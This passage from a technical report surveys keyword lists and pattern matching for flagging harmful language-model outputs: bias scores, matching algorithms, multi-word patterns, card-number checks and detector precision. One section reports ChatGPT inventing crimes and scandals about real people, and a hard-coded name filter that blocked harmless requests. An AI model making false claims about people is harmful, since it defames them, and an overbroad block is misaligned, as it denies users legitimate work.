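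Martinková and colleagues also found that models in Czech and Slovak had higher scores for male subjects, because of words about violence, death and sickness. Completions of "My son is …" included "murderer" and "sick", but a sentence about a sick son is not usually an attack on him.

A low score can also be misleading. Two of the nine Scandinavian models that Touileb and Nozza tested had the lowest scores, never above 0.0051, because they mostly returned nonsense such as punctuation. The length of the completion also affects the score. In the original study, GPT-2 could return several words where BERT returned one, and a completion counted as a hit if it contained any listed word. Nozza and colleagues attributed GPT-2's higher average across the categories, 6.2% against 3.1% for BERT, to this difference in the test.

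The score ignores hurtful sentences that contain no listed word. To look for these, Touileb and Nozza also translated the completed sentences into English and ran them through Perspective. The Norwegian model NorBERT had almost equal HurtLex scores for women and men, at 4.26% and 4.28% averaged over the categories. But Perspective rated 2.77% of its output as toxic sentences about women and 1.20% as toxic sentences about men. Perspective has its own biases, so it can't settle which result is right, but a conclusion about gender is weak if it changes with the detector.

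HONEST is still used. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a Python package that includes it, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the datasets that allow comparisons across cultures. Such comparisons need particular care because each language has its own list, with its own mistakes. Martinková and colleagues report scores of up to 0.132 for West Slavic models and up to 0.0495 for Scandinavian ones. They attribute this gap to the models, but some of it may come from differences between the lists.

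### Labelling context and severity

The Multilingual Offensive Lexicon (MOL) started from real comments instead of a foreign list. *Identifying Offensive Expressions of Opinion in Context* (Vargas, Carvalho and Góes, 2021) describes how a linguist extracted 1,000 expressions from 7,000 Brazilian Portuguese social media comments. The linguist first checked whether an expression had a pejorative connotation, then whether the writer was using it to disparage someone.

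Three annotators then labelled every expression, judging 613 to be offensive regardless of context and 387 to be context-dependent. "Inútil" (useless) is in the second group, since "this smartphone is useless" doesn't insult anyone. The annotators' average kappa was 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa for individual pairs ranged from 0.60 to 0.87, so some of the labels depend on who did the labelling.

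MOL also includes implicit insults. In the comments, telling someone to "go back to the cage" implied that the person was a thief, and "weeding a farm" implied unemployment. A dictionary search would probably not have found either. But such expressions carry these meanings only in a particular place and time. Although MOL has an English version, "weeding a farm" in English just means farm work. Of the 1,000 expressions, 350 concern party politics, and many of those will probably become outdated as parties and politicians change.

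Each entry needs a label for severity, separate from any label for how much its harmfulness depends on context. Vargas and colleagues marked 91 expressions as swearing, which they define as highly aggressive, and the other 909 as offensive. But a mild swear word can be rude in nearly every context and still do little harm, while "I know where you live" is usually innocent and occasionally a serious threat. A single label for both properties would misclassify one of these expressions.

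Each entry also needs a record of its origin. In the lists that Liartis and colleagues built, an entry consists of the term, a description of its offensive and innocent meanings, the identity it targets and a link to its source. A date is a useful addition. A record for a privacy entry might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry | lives at |
| Category | Privacy violation |
| Harmful use | Gives a private person's address |
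| Innocent use | "The otter lives at the river's edge" |
| Context-dependent | Yes |
| Severity | High if the person is identifiable |
| Source and date | Labelled outputs, December 2026 |

If the list's owner records a source and date for each entry, they can find every entry from a source that later proves unreliable, as the Czech HurtLex did. They can also use the date to see which entries are due for review.

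### A short, precise list or a long, inclusive one

Bassignana and colleagues published two versions of HurtLex. The conservative version contains only translations of meanings that the experts labelled offensive. The inclusive version adds words that are insulting only as metaphors and words that are merely negative. Adding entries usually raises recall and lowers precision, so which version is better depends on the purpose.

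The hypothetical list from the first section flagged 150 of 10,000 outputs, including 60 of the 100 harmful ones. Suppose its owner adds "address", which flags 10 more harmful outputs and 400 more harmless ones. Recall rises from 60% to 70%, but precision falls from 40% to 12.5%, since only 70 of the 560 flagged outputs are now harmful. If the owner instead deletes an entry that was the only match for 5 harmful outputs and 50 harmless ones, recall falls to 55% and precision rises to 58%.

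If every hit blocks an answer, the owner should delete the bad entry and leave "address" out. If a hit only sends the output to a classifier, it may be reasonable to run 410 extra checks to catch 10 more harmful outputs. A required minimum size, such as the 10,000 keywords in the Chinese standards, pushes builders towards the long list regardless of how the hits are used.

A long list can still have low recall. The English list of Liartis and colleagues has 3,904 entries, but the part of their system that relies on it found only 29% or 36% of hateful tweets, depending on which language model checked the matches. This check removed words used innocently, which helps explain the 94% precision with the better model but may also have lowered recall. Most of the hateful tweets that this part missed probably contained no listed term.

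With context labels, the owner can keep one master list and use only the context-independent entries for blocking and all the entries for review. This works for insults, where MOL's annotators labeled more than 60% of the entries context-independent. For privacy, the blocking list would be almost empty because nearly every entry is harmless in most uses.

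## Matching words and multi-word expressions

Two programs can search the same output with the same list and get different hits because their matching rules differ. For the entry "lives at", one program might find "LIVES AT" and "lived at" while another finds neither. The rules matter even more for a phrase such as "leaked her address", whose wording varies with the tense, the victim and the number of addresses.

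### From raw text to a match

Suppose a list has the entries "leak", "address" and "home address", and a model writes "She’s LEAKED Marta’s home-address." A typical program processes the sentence in five steps:

1. It normalises the text, converting capitals to lower case and giving each character and punctuation mark a single form. The hyphen becomes a space and the curly apostrophes become straight ones: "she's leaked marta's home address."
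2. It splits the text into tokens, which here are whole words and punctuation marks, not the fragments that language models use.
3. It reduces each word to its base form, the form a dictionary would list, so "leaked" becomes "leak".
4. It searches for the entries and finds all three.
5. It resolves overlaps. "Address" and "home address" match the same word, so it keeps the longer one and reports two matches, "leak" and "home address".

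Normalisation is difficult because text that looks the same can be encoded in different ways in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. For example, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and a space can be an ordinary space or one that prevents a line break. Unicode's standard conversions can unify both pairs, but they don't unify curly and straight apostrophes, so the program needs its own rule for those.

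These steps also discard information. Lowercasing makes "US" and "us" identical. Reducing "lives at" to "live at" lets the program find "lived at", but it also produces a match in "an album recorded live at Wembley". The list entries have to go through the same steps as the text, because the entry "lives at" will never match a text in which every "lives" has become "live".

Overlaps don't affect whether the any-entry rule flags an output, but they affect scores that count matches. At ten points per keyword, as in Akram and colleagues' scoring, "home address" would score 20 points if "address" were also on the list. *Improving Automatic Hate Speech Detection with Multiword Expression Features* (Zampieri, Illina and Fohr, 2021) keeps only the longest expression when a word belongs to two, which can discard a genuine match. *Edition 2.0 of the PARSEME Shared Task on Multilingual Identification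 and Paraphrasing* (Scholivet, Savary and colleagues, 2026) gives a Portuguese sentence meaning "we have a plan and an intention", in which one verb belongs to two expressions. "Leaked her address and phone number" has the same structure, and a program that assigns each word to a single expression would report only one of the two leaks.

### Substrings and whole words

Substring matching looks for an entry anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word. The entry "ass" matches "assistant", "class", "passport" and "embassy". Chatbots regularly describe themselves as assistants, so this one entry could flag a large number of harmless answers.

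Whole-word matching avoids this. ETOX, which searches text with the Toxicity-200 lists, counts a word only if spaces or punctuation surround it, as Ortega, Ahmad and Chen (2024) explain in *Nollywood*. It would not match "assistant", but it would also miss "asses" and "dumbass" unless the list contained them separately. Reducing words to their base forms would catch "asses" but not "dumbass". Compounds are a bigger difficulty in German, where "Privatadresse" (private address) is a single word and whole-word matching for "Adresse" doesn't find it. A reasonable compromise is to use whole-word matching for short entries and substring matching for long, distinctive ones.

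Whole-word matching fails in Chinese, Japanese and Thai if the program relies on spaces, because these scripts don't put spaces between words. In "他的家庭住址是" (his home address is), the word for address, "住址", has characters on both sides, so the program never treats it as a separate word. Substring matching finds it but also finds words that aren't there. "发展中国家" means "developing country", and its third and fourth characters spell "中国" (China), although one belongs to "developing" and the other to "country". The usual remedy is a segmenter, a program that estimates where words begin and end, but its errors cause matching errors. If it treats "家庭住址" (home address) as one word, the entry "住址" goes unmatched again.

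Totok, Ermolaev and colleagues (2025), in *Team The Toxinators 2000 at TextDetox CLEF 2025/Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, compared two ways of removing toxic language from sentences. One method deleted any whole word that contained a listed string, and the other deleted only the string. They scored the results from 0 to 1 on a combined measure of reduced toxicity, preserved meaning and fluency. In English, deleting the whole word scored higher (0.473 against 0.430). In Japanese, it scored 0.441, practically the same as leaving the text alone (0.440), while deleting only the string scored 0.636. Japanese is written without spaces between words, which could explain this result, but Totok and colleagues don't propose that explanation, and the whole-word method scored slightly higher in Chinese (0.516 against 0.501), which also lacks spaces.

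### Searching for thousands of phrases at once

The simplest search program looks through the output for the first entry on the list, then starts again for the second, and so on. *Efficient String Matching* (Aho and Corasick, 1975) describes how to find every entry in a single pass. The method turns the list into an automaton, a network of states that the program moves between as it reads. The current state represents the longest stretch of text, ending at the latest character, that could be the beginning of an entry.

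For a list containing "her home address", "home address" and "home phone", the automaton treats each word as one symbol. The first step in building it is to add a path from state 0 for each entry, with entries that begin with the same words sharing states. Each state then gets a fallback state for when the next word doesn't continue its path. The fallback is the state for the longest ending of the matched words that also begins an entry. After "her home", that ending is "home". Finally, each state is set to also report any entries that its fallback state reports.

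| State | Words matched | Next word and state | Fallback | Entries reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | her → 1, home → 4, any other → 0 | none | none |
| 1 | her | home → 2 | 0 | none |
| 2 | her home | address → 3 | 4 | none |
| 3 | her home address | none | 5 | her home address, home address |
| 4 | home | address → 5, phone → 6 | 0 | none |
| 5 | home address | none | 0 | home address |
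| 6 | home phone | none | 0 | home phone |

Suppose the output is "Here is her home phone". The program stays in state 0 for the first two words, then moves to state 1 on "her" and state 2 on "home". State 2 has no path for "phone", so the program falls back to state 4, which has one, and moves to state 6, where it reports "home phone". It processes the five words in six moves, without rereading "home".

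Aho and Corasick prove that a text of n symbols always takes fewer than 2n moves, however many entries the list has. Building the automaton takes time proportional to the combined length of the entries, m. If the search finds z matches, the total running time is:

O(m + n + z)

In a library search program, the method cut the running time to between a fifth and a tenth of the original. Updates are also fast, since rebuilding the automaton after someone adds an entry takes only about m steps.

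Aho and Corasick used letters as symbols, which gives substring matching. With the entries "he", "she", "his" and "hers", their program finds "she", "he" and "hers" inside "ushers". Using words as symbols gives whole-word matching. Either way, the automaton finds only exact sequences. Running it over base forms lets "leak" match "leaking" and "leaked", but one unexpected word in the middle of a phrase still prevents a match.

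### Kinds of multi-word expression

A multi-word expression is a phrase whose meaning or force is lost when its words are taken one by one. "You people" can be contemptuous, though neither word is on its own. It is a fixed phrase, always the same words in the same order, so searching for the exact string is enough to find it. The search can still return a false match when the two words happen to be adjacent, as in "I can show you people who recovered fully".

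Many other expressions inflect. "Leaked her address" and "leaking their addresses" describe the same act but share no word forms. Combining four forms of the verb, seven possessives ("my" to "their") and two forms of the noun gives 56 strings, none of which matches "leaked Marta's address". Word order can change too. Scholivet and colleagues cite a Romanian expression for giving advice that also appears as "advice has been given", with the noun plural and before the verb.

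Other words can also come between the parts of an expression. The French "fait partie" (is part) can become "fait toujours partie" (is still part), and "turn into" can become "turn China into". Such gaps are common in the privacy category because people usually say whose address they mean, or describe it as a home address or an old one.

Idioms are the hardest to cover with single words, because each word is harmless on its own. "Somebody should pay her a visit" can be a threat, but a list containing "pay" or "visit" would match too much harmless text to be useful. The list has to include the whole expression, and even then a match may be literal, as in "I spilled the beans in the kitchen", an example from *Easy as PIE?* (Golan Hashiloni, Hefetz and Bar, 2025). In Japanese, "before breakfast" can describe a very easy task or the time of an early meeting.

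### Three patterns for one phrase

The phrase "leaked her address" can go on a list in at least three forms:

- An exact string: `leaked her address`
- A pattern with a bounded gap: `\bleak(s|ed|ing)?(\W+\w+){0,3}\W+address(es)?\b`. This means any form of "leak", then up to three other words, then "address" or "addresses".
- A pattern over base forms and grammatical relations: the verb "leak" with the noun "address" as its direct object or, in a passive sentence, as its subject.

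The table shows what each pattern finds in six invented sentences. "Yes" in the second column means the sentence describes somebody leaking a person's address. It doesn't mean the sentence is harmful, since none of the six reveals an address.

| Sentence | Address leaked? | Exact string | Bounded gap | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He leaked her address last night. | Yes | hit | hit | hit |
| They are leaking their critics' addresses. | Yes | miss | hit | hit |
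| Her address was leaked on a forum. | Yes | miss | miss | hit |
| He leaked her full name, phone number and home address. | Yes | miss | miss | miss |
| The roof leaked during her address to the shareholders. | No | no hit | false hit | no hit |
| Someone leaked her address to the nation before she gave it. | No | false hit | false hit | false hit |
| Errors | | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The gap pattern finds one more leak than the exact string but also flags the leaking roof, so both methods make the same number of errors. Allowing seven inserted words would catch the fourth sentence, but it would also match "They leaked her name, so she changed her address". Zampieri, Ramisch and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Multiword Expressions in Tweets for Hate Speech Detection*, tried several maximum gaps when searching tweets for ordinary expressions, and three words worked best. They handled word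 order by storing "take pictures" and "pictures taken" as separate entries. Similarly, a second gap pattern with "address" before "leaked" would find the third sentence.

The grammar pattern misses the fourth sentence because the direct object of "leaked" is "name", and "address" is only joined to it by "and". Extending the pattern to follow such links could fix this. None of the patterns can handle the last sentence, where "address" means a speech, because the words and grammar are the same as those of a real leak.

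Grammatical relations come from a parser, a program that labels the role of each word in a sentence. Parsing is slower than searching for strings and adds errors, which the table leaves out by treating every parse as correct. To save time, a program can first search for "leak" and "address" with an automaton and then parse only the sentences that contain both. Commercial filters are more limited. Bedrock allows at most three words, just enough for the exact string. Microsoft Foundry accepts regular expressions, so it could use the gap pattern.

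### Adding expressions to hate speech classifiers

A classifier can learn about phrases without a list, but telling it which words belong together might still help. Zampieri, Illina and Fohr tested this in 2021 on two collections of tweets. HatEval has about 13,000 tweets, of which 42% are hateful towards women or immigrants. Founta, with spam removed, has about 86,000, of which 6% are hateful.

The list of 1,855 expressions came from a collection of online reviews in which annotators had already marked them. Its entries were everyday expressions such as "thank you" and "take off", so it was not a harm lexicon. The matching program reduced the words in each tweet to their base forms and allowed one extra word within an expression. It found at least one expression in about a quarter of the HatEval training tweets.

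The baseline classifier received a numerical representation of the whole tweet. The extended classifier also received the type of expression that each word belonged to, such as "verbal idiom", and a numerical representation of each word inside an expression. Zampieri and colleagues compared the two by macro-F1, which is the F1 score averaged over the classes. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R).

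The best versions raised macro-F1 from 65.7% to 66.8% on HatEval and from 72.2% to 73.0% on Founta. The gain on HatEval was larger, from 65.0% to 67.6%, among test tweets that contained at least one expression. The gain on HatEval came from fewer false alarms. The extended classifier recognised 62.0% of the harmless tweets, up from 58.4%, but caught 72.4% of the hateful ones, down from 75.6%. On Founta, it caught more hateful tweets (27.5%, up from 24.7%) but made slightly more mistakes on the rest.

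In 2022, Zampieri and colleagues first tested how well a list finds expressions. They searched 500 tweets with a list of 3,255 expressions and compared the results with those of taggers built on BERT, a small language model that analyses text but doesn't write it. The list had a precision of 45.5% and a recall of 21.0%, against 60.4% and 37.9% for the best tagger. The list lacked 78% of the expressions in the tweets, so better matching could hardly have raised its recall above 22%, but adding entries could have raised it a lot.

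They then used both methods to supply features to hate speech classifiers, on four collections of tweets. They tested the 2021 design and a new one, with these macro-F1 scores:

| Classifier | Expressions found by | Waseem | Davidson | Founta | HatEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | not used | 79.5 | 72.1 | 72.4 | 64.1 | 72.0 |
| 2021 design | list | 81.3 | 72.2 | 71.6 | 66.5 | 72.9 |
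| 2021 design | tagger | 80.8 | 71.0 | 71.8 | 66.1 | 72.4 |
| 2022 design | list | 82.3 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 65.1 | 73.3 |
| 2022 design | tagger | 81.9 | 73.3 | 74.1 | 64.9 | 73.5 |

The new design gained up to 1.5 points on average, but the expressions may not account for the whole gain. It also received a numerical representation of every word in the tweet, which the baseline lacked, and the experiment did not test those representations without the expressions. The older design is a somewhat fairer comparison because it received representations only of words inside expressions. It gained less than a point on average, and on Founta it scored below the baseline, although the same design had improved results on that collection a year earlier. The tagger was much better than the list at finding expressions, but they did not differ significantly in detecting hate speech.

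So the benefit of these features is small and not very reliable. A list of offensive expressions might help a classifier more than expressions such as "thank you" and "take off" do, but these experiments didn't test such a list.

### How well language models find expressions

Another option is to ask a language model which expressions a text contains. Golan Hashiloni and colleagues did this without training the models for the task. On 200 English sentences, GPT-4o-mini reached a macro-F1 of 91.2% at finding idioms, compared with 77.1% for an earlier system that was trained to do this. The researchers read the 43 English errors from one run and found that 24 concerned where an idiom ended, such as whether "hold a candle to" includes the "to". The model labelled a literal phrase as an idiom in only two cases. The test was fairly easy, though, because none of the idioms had other words inserted.

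The models did worse on *CoAM* (2024), a collection of about 1,300 English sentences with all types of expression, including interrupted ones. On a stricter measure that requires every word of an expression to be right, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had an F1 of 51.6% and GPT-4o had 40.3%. A 72-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen, trained on the task, reached 57.8%, and a rule-based system reached 32.4%. The scores are low partly because people disagree about what counts as an expression. For example, GPT-4o listed "key to success", which arguably qualifies but which the annotators had not marked.

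Trained models also did better in the 2026 PARSEME competition, which Scholivet and colleagues organised in 17 languages, not including English. A 2020 system based on a multilingual version of BERT won with an F1 of 57.3%. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored 23.3% with a plain prompt. *MorphoFiltered-Gemini at MWE-2026 PARSEME 2.0 Subtask 1* (Moise and Nisioi, 2026) used a small Gemini model and added a grammatical filter because the model listed too many phrases, but still scored only 17.1%. *Cheese it up* (Bagdasarov, Alves and Teich, 2026) found that a relative of BERT outperformed large language models in French. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multiword Expressions in Multilingual and Code-Switched Contexts* (Laureano De Leon, 2025) found that GPT-4 also failed to beat a small trained model on ambiguous expressions in English, Portuguese and Galician.

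*PARSEME 2.0 Multilingual Corpus of Multiword Expressions* (Savary, Scholivet and colleagues, 2026) concludes that general language models don't have enough knowledge to solve the task. That is probably too strong, because the competition's organisers deliberately kept their prompts simple and none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

For the owner of a harm lexicon, the most useful PARSEME results are the separate scores for different kinds of expression. These are the winning system's:

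| Expressions | F1 |
|---|---|
| Present in the training data | 77.5% |
| Present there in the identical form | 81.4% |
| Present there in a different form | 64.0% |
| Absent from the training data | 23.8% |
| Without inserted words | 59.0% |
| With inserted words | 37.9% |

None of these tests covered harmful phrases, but the first row mostly matches the situation of a list's owner, who already knows the phrases and needs to recognise them in new sentences. A small model trained on examples of the listed phrases could plausibly do some of the work of gap and grammar patterns, but it would help much less with phrases that nobody had thought to list.

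## Privacy violation as a worked example

People use "privacy violation" to mean at least three things. A model's output can contain personal data, such as a stranger's card number. It can help someone invade another person's privacy, for instance by explaining how to read a partner's messages. Or it can pass information to the wrong recipient, as when an assistant tells an employer about an employee's medical appointment. Patterns can find the card number, and a list of phrases can find some of the help with spying, but neither can detect that the employer shouldn't have received the message.

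Published definitions tend to combine different kinds of privacy violation. *DialogGuard* (Luo, 2025) rates chatbots' answers for five kinds of harm on a scale from 0 to 2. An answer gets a 2 for privacy if it exposes, requests or makes up personal data, or if it gives instructions that could compromise someone's confidentiality. A leaked phone number and a guide to hacking would therefore get the same score, though they might have no words in common.

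### Card numbers and other fixed formats

Some personal data has a fixed format. A US Social Security number has groups of three, two and four digits, and most payment card numbers have 16 digits. A regular expression can describe either format, so a program can find numbers that nobody has put on a list. But it will also find tracking numbers, part numbers and invoice numbers with the same format.

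Card numbers have a built-in test that rules out most of these. The last digit is a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the others by a method that the IBM engineer Hans Peter Luhn devised in the 1950s. To apply the Luhn check, a program takes three steps:

1. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit comes to more than 9, it subtracts 9.
3. It adds everything up. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

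Here is the calculation for 4012 8888 8888 1881, a number that payment companies publish for testing software:

| Step | First four | Second four | Third four | Last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | 4 0 1 2 | 8 8 8 8 | 8 8 8 8 | 1 8 8 1 |
| Every second digit doubled | 8 0 2 2 | 16 8 16 8 | 16 8 16 8 | 2 8 16 1 |
| 9 subtracted where needed | 8 0 2 2 | 7 8 7 8 | 7 8 7 8 | 2 8 7 1 |
| Sum | 12 | 30 | 30 | 18 |

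The total is 90, so the number passes. Changing any single digit would make it fail. For example, if the last digit were 2, the total would be 91. But whatever the first 15 digits are, one of the ten possible final digits will pass, so about one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes the check. If a shop's chatbot writes 1,000 random 16-digit tracking numbers a day, the check reduces the false alarms from 1,000 to about 100.

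Nearby words can help rule out many of the remaining false matches. The program can look for trigger words such as "card", "Visa" or "expires" within a few words of the number, and treat "tracking" or "parcel" as evidence against a match. Trigger words matter even more for Social Security numbers, which have no check digit. Using nearby words to raise or lower a score is safer than requiring a trigger word, because a column of leaked card numbers may have the word "card" only at the top.

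A number that passes the check might not belong to anyone. The one in the table passes, but a chatbot that gives it to a programmer testing a payment form hasn't violated anyone's privacy. The detector's owner can list well-known test numbers as exceptions.

### Patterns and trained models in 2026

Names and street addresses have no fixed format, so detection tools find them with named entity recognition, in which a trained model labels the people, places and organisations in a text. Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, uses patterns to find structured data and a trained model to find names, by default one from the software library spaCy (*Mind the Gap*, 2026). *SurrogateShield* (2026) calls Presidio the current state of practice for companies. It also points out that customers who use Amazon's or Google's cloud services for the same job have to send them the text that is supposed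 to stay private.

*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compared four designs on one sample task, in which a language model turns résumés into profiles. The designs removed personal data from the text before it reached the model, but a company could run the same tools on a model's outputs. Regular expressions alone were by far the fastest, but they caught only 88.9% of the personal data and missed every name that wasn't known in advance. Presidio, Presidio with extra patterns, and a lighter combination of patterns and spaCy's entity model all caught 100% and left the business terms in place. The lighter combination took about 13 milliseconds and Presidio took 2.8 times as long, but the difference hardly matters when the language model takes more than nine seconds.

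A perfect score on one sample task is weak evidence of performance on messier text. *PIIBench* (2026) merges test data from several sources. Presidio had the highest F1 of the systems tested on it, at 13.9%. General entity models scored lower, as did Piiranha, a model trained specifically to find personal data, at 4.6%. Piiranha had been trained on a single dataset and performed poorly on the variety of data types in the benchmark.

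These low scores probably reflect the benchmark as well as the tools. Presidio's F1 on email addresses was 12.8%, even though they are among the easiest things to describe with a pattern, so differences in labelling may explain part of the result. Presidio also has a recogniser for card numbers but found none of the 23, possibly because the numbers were invented. Nine out of ten random numbers fail the Luhn check, and a tool that applies the check would correctly reject them.

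Newer trained models also make mistakes. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) tested OpenAI's privacy-filter, a small model that looks for eight types of personal data, on 100 synthetic samples. The model's precision was 61.9% and its recall was 62.7%. Dates accounted for 44.5% of the false positives, and the most common misses were addresses in languages other than English. Dates are hard to classify because the same string can be a patient's birthday or the day of a football match.

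For a developer choosing a detector today, it is still sensible to use patterns for numbers and a trained model for names and addresses. The trained model would probably have flagged part of the output about Marta Quill's flat above the bakery on Tanner Row, which the three-entry list in the first section missed. But it would also label a person and a place in "Jane Austen lived in Chawton", which is not a privacy violation. Detecting a violation also requires knowing whether the person is alive, whether the address is already public and whether anyone objects.

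### The names ChatGPT would not write

ChatGPT's name filter came to light in late November 2024, when users noticed that the chatbot ended the chat with an error such as "I'm unable to produce a response" whenever it had to write "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza, and traced the behaviour to a hard-coded filter on the model's output, which did not apply to OpenAI's service for developers.

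The filter may have started with Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed corporate misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley and a newspaper article about it. Turley told 404 Media that he hadn't sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Zittrain said he hadn't asked for a block.

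OpenAI explained very little. In a New York Times report that Deccan Herald ran as *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a spokesperson said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, but declined to discuss individual cases. The company said of David Mayer that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", and it removed the block in early December. The other names stayed blocked. MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of a conservative advocacy group, found that ChatGPT still wouldn't discuss Turley the following April.

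The block affected everyone with the same name. One David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, had already suffered from a list of names, because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias. According to his family, he had trouble with travel, payments and academic correspondence until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not say whether ChatGPT's block was related to him. As Ars Technica pointed out, a teacher with a student called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list, and anyone could have stopped ChatGPT from reading their web page by putting a blocked name on it.

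The filter successfully detected the string "Brian Hood", but the harm was a false claim about Hood. Nearly everything else ChatGPT might write about him, or about another Brian Hood, was harmless. A narrower rule could have blocked the name only near words such as "prison" and "bribery". That rule would have blocked many fewer harmless answers, but it would still have blocked an accurate account of OpenAI's mistake.

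### Help with invading someone's privacy

Instructions for spying on someone may contain no personal data, so patterns for card numbers don't help detect them, though phrases sometimes do. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) pairs harmful requests with harmless ones in similar wording. One harmful request is for help copying a coworker's private files from a shared PC, and its harmless partner is for help backing up one's own files from a shared PC. Both contain "files" and "shared PC", but the harmful one also contains "without them knowing", which a list could include.

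Outputs about invading privacy range from news summaries to working plans, and a yes-or-no label omits much of the difference between them. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model that rates safe answers 0 and harmful ones from 1 to 4. The levels depend partly on whether an answer discusses, explains or encourages the harm, and whether it affects one person or many.

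For privacy, level 1 is educational. It includes news and statistics about privacy, explanations of how attacks harm people, and discussion of past data breaches. Level 2 covers films and other fiction about hacking, general information about methods, and answers to users who want to make a blocklist to protect themselves from data leaks. It is strange to put those answers at a higher level than discussion of real attacks. Level 3 covers detailed instructions and actual personal data such as Social Security numbers. Level 4 covers endorsing privacy invasion, giving actionable plans for obtaining government or company secrets, and revealing such secrets.

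So an answer about data breaches belongs at the bottom of the scale, and many safety policies would not count it as harmful at all. Yin and colleagues tested their own model and six others, including GPT-4o, on answers from all 11 of their topics. The models flagged 6.5% to 21.1% of level 1 answers and 73.4% to 95.2% of level 3 answers. Yin and colleagues left level 1 out of the yes-or-no part of their training data because including it made their model worse on other benchmarks.

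The boundaries between levels are not sharp. On a sample of 200 answers across all topics, the annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.53. Level 3 also involves two different detection tasks, because a pattern can find a Social Security number, but finding a guide to surveillance requires recognising instructions.

### How Luo built the DialogGuard list

DialogGuard mainly uses language models as judges. Luo also built a word list for comparison, and it is a useful example because the construction rules, some of the privacy entries and the results are all public. The list followed three principles:

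1. Precision matters more than coverage. Luo left out general or ambiguous words such as "manipulate", "secretly" and "propaganda".
2. Entries come from the definition of each category. Luo brainstormed candidates and then revised the list after looking at sample answers.
3. Phrases are allowed as well as single words. Examples from other categories are "you people" and "if you really loved me".

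The program applies the any-entry rule with case-insensitive substring matching.

The published privacy entries include "data breach", "identity theft", "phishing", "malware", "unauthorized access", "hidden camera", "hack into", "secretly monitor", "without their consent" and "leak their private information". Several of these name a topic rather than an act. Journalists use "data breach" and "identity theft" to report on such events, and a bank's chatbot would use "phishing" mostly to warn customers about it. "Hack into" and "secretly monitor" name acts, but people tend to name an act more often when warning against it than when explaining how to do it.

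The table shows how the published sample entries would treat four invented outputs, one for each of BingoGuard's levels:

| Level | Invented output | Entries found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After the data breach, the shop told its customers to watch for identity theft. | data breach, identity theft |
| 2 | In the film, a clerk opens a phishing email and the thieves get into the bank. | phishing |
| 3 | Set up the app while she's out, and her messages will appear on your phone. | none |
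| 4 | These are the names of the ministry's undercover officers. | none |

The entries match the two least serious of these four outputs and miss the other two. The table illustrates how the list can fail, not how often it does, because the full list has more entries and real answers at the higher levels often contain words such as "malware" or "hack into". It also shows why adding more topic words would be unlikely to help with the last two rows.

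With substring matching, these entries also find "data breaches" and "secretly monitoring", but not "hacked into" or "leaked her private information". "Malware" also matches "Malwarebytes", a security program that a chatbot might recommend.

### Results for the list and its competitors

Luo tested the list on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of model-written answers that people had labelled for several kinds of harm. About half of the answers in the privacy test were violations. Luo also used sample answers from this dataset to revise the list, so the list may do less well on other text.

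One competing method was a zero-shot entailment classifier, a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. Luo used it without further training to estimate whether an answer fitted a label for the harm. Another was a two-step judge, in which a language model scores the answer and gives its reasons, then a second one reads the answer and the first verdict and gives its own score. The final score is a weighted average, with 70% of the weight on the first score. Luo ran the two-step judge with three models.

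| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.864 | 0.495 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.640 | 0.932 |
| Two-step judge, DeepSeek | 0.900 | 0.720 |
| Two-step judge, GPT-4o-mini | 0.825 | 0.940 |
| Two-step judge, Qwen-Plus | 0.832 | 0.940 |

The list missed just over half of the violations, but its hits were usually right, as Luo had intended. It had higher precision than two of the three judges. However, the DeepSeek judge had higher precision and recall than the list, so designing the list for precision doesn't fully explain its low recall.

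Recall was even lower in the other four categories, at 0.333 for psychological harm, 0.252 for discrimination, 0.186 for insults and 0.143 for mental manipulation. Precision was at least 0.9 in each. Privacy may have been easier because technical terms such as "phishing" have few synonyms, whereas there are many ways to insult or manipulate someone. Luo's appendix describes only the lists for privacy, manipulation and discrimination, so it is unclear how the lists for insults and psychological harm were built.

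### What happens to precision when violations are rare

A precision of 0.864 depends on a test in which about half of the answers are violations. To estimate precision in ordinary use, one needs the false positive rate. Luo doesn't report it, but the published AUC makes it possible to work it out. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a detector gives a random harmful answer a higher score than a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A word list has only two scores, so its AUC is the average of its recall, r, and the share of harmless answers it leaves alone, 1 − f. Rearranging this gives:

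f = 1 + r − 2 × AUC = 1 + 0.495 − 2 × 0.706 = 0.083

The false positive rate is therefore about 8.3%. If one output in 100 is a violation, the precision formula from the first section gives:

precision = (0.495 × 0.01) / (0.495 × 0.01 + 0.083 × 0.99) = 0.057

Only about 6% of the list's hits would be real violations. If one output in 1,000 is a violation, the figure falls to 0.6%.

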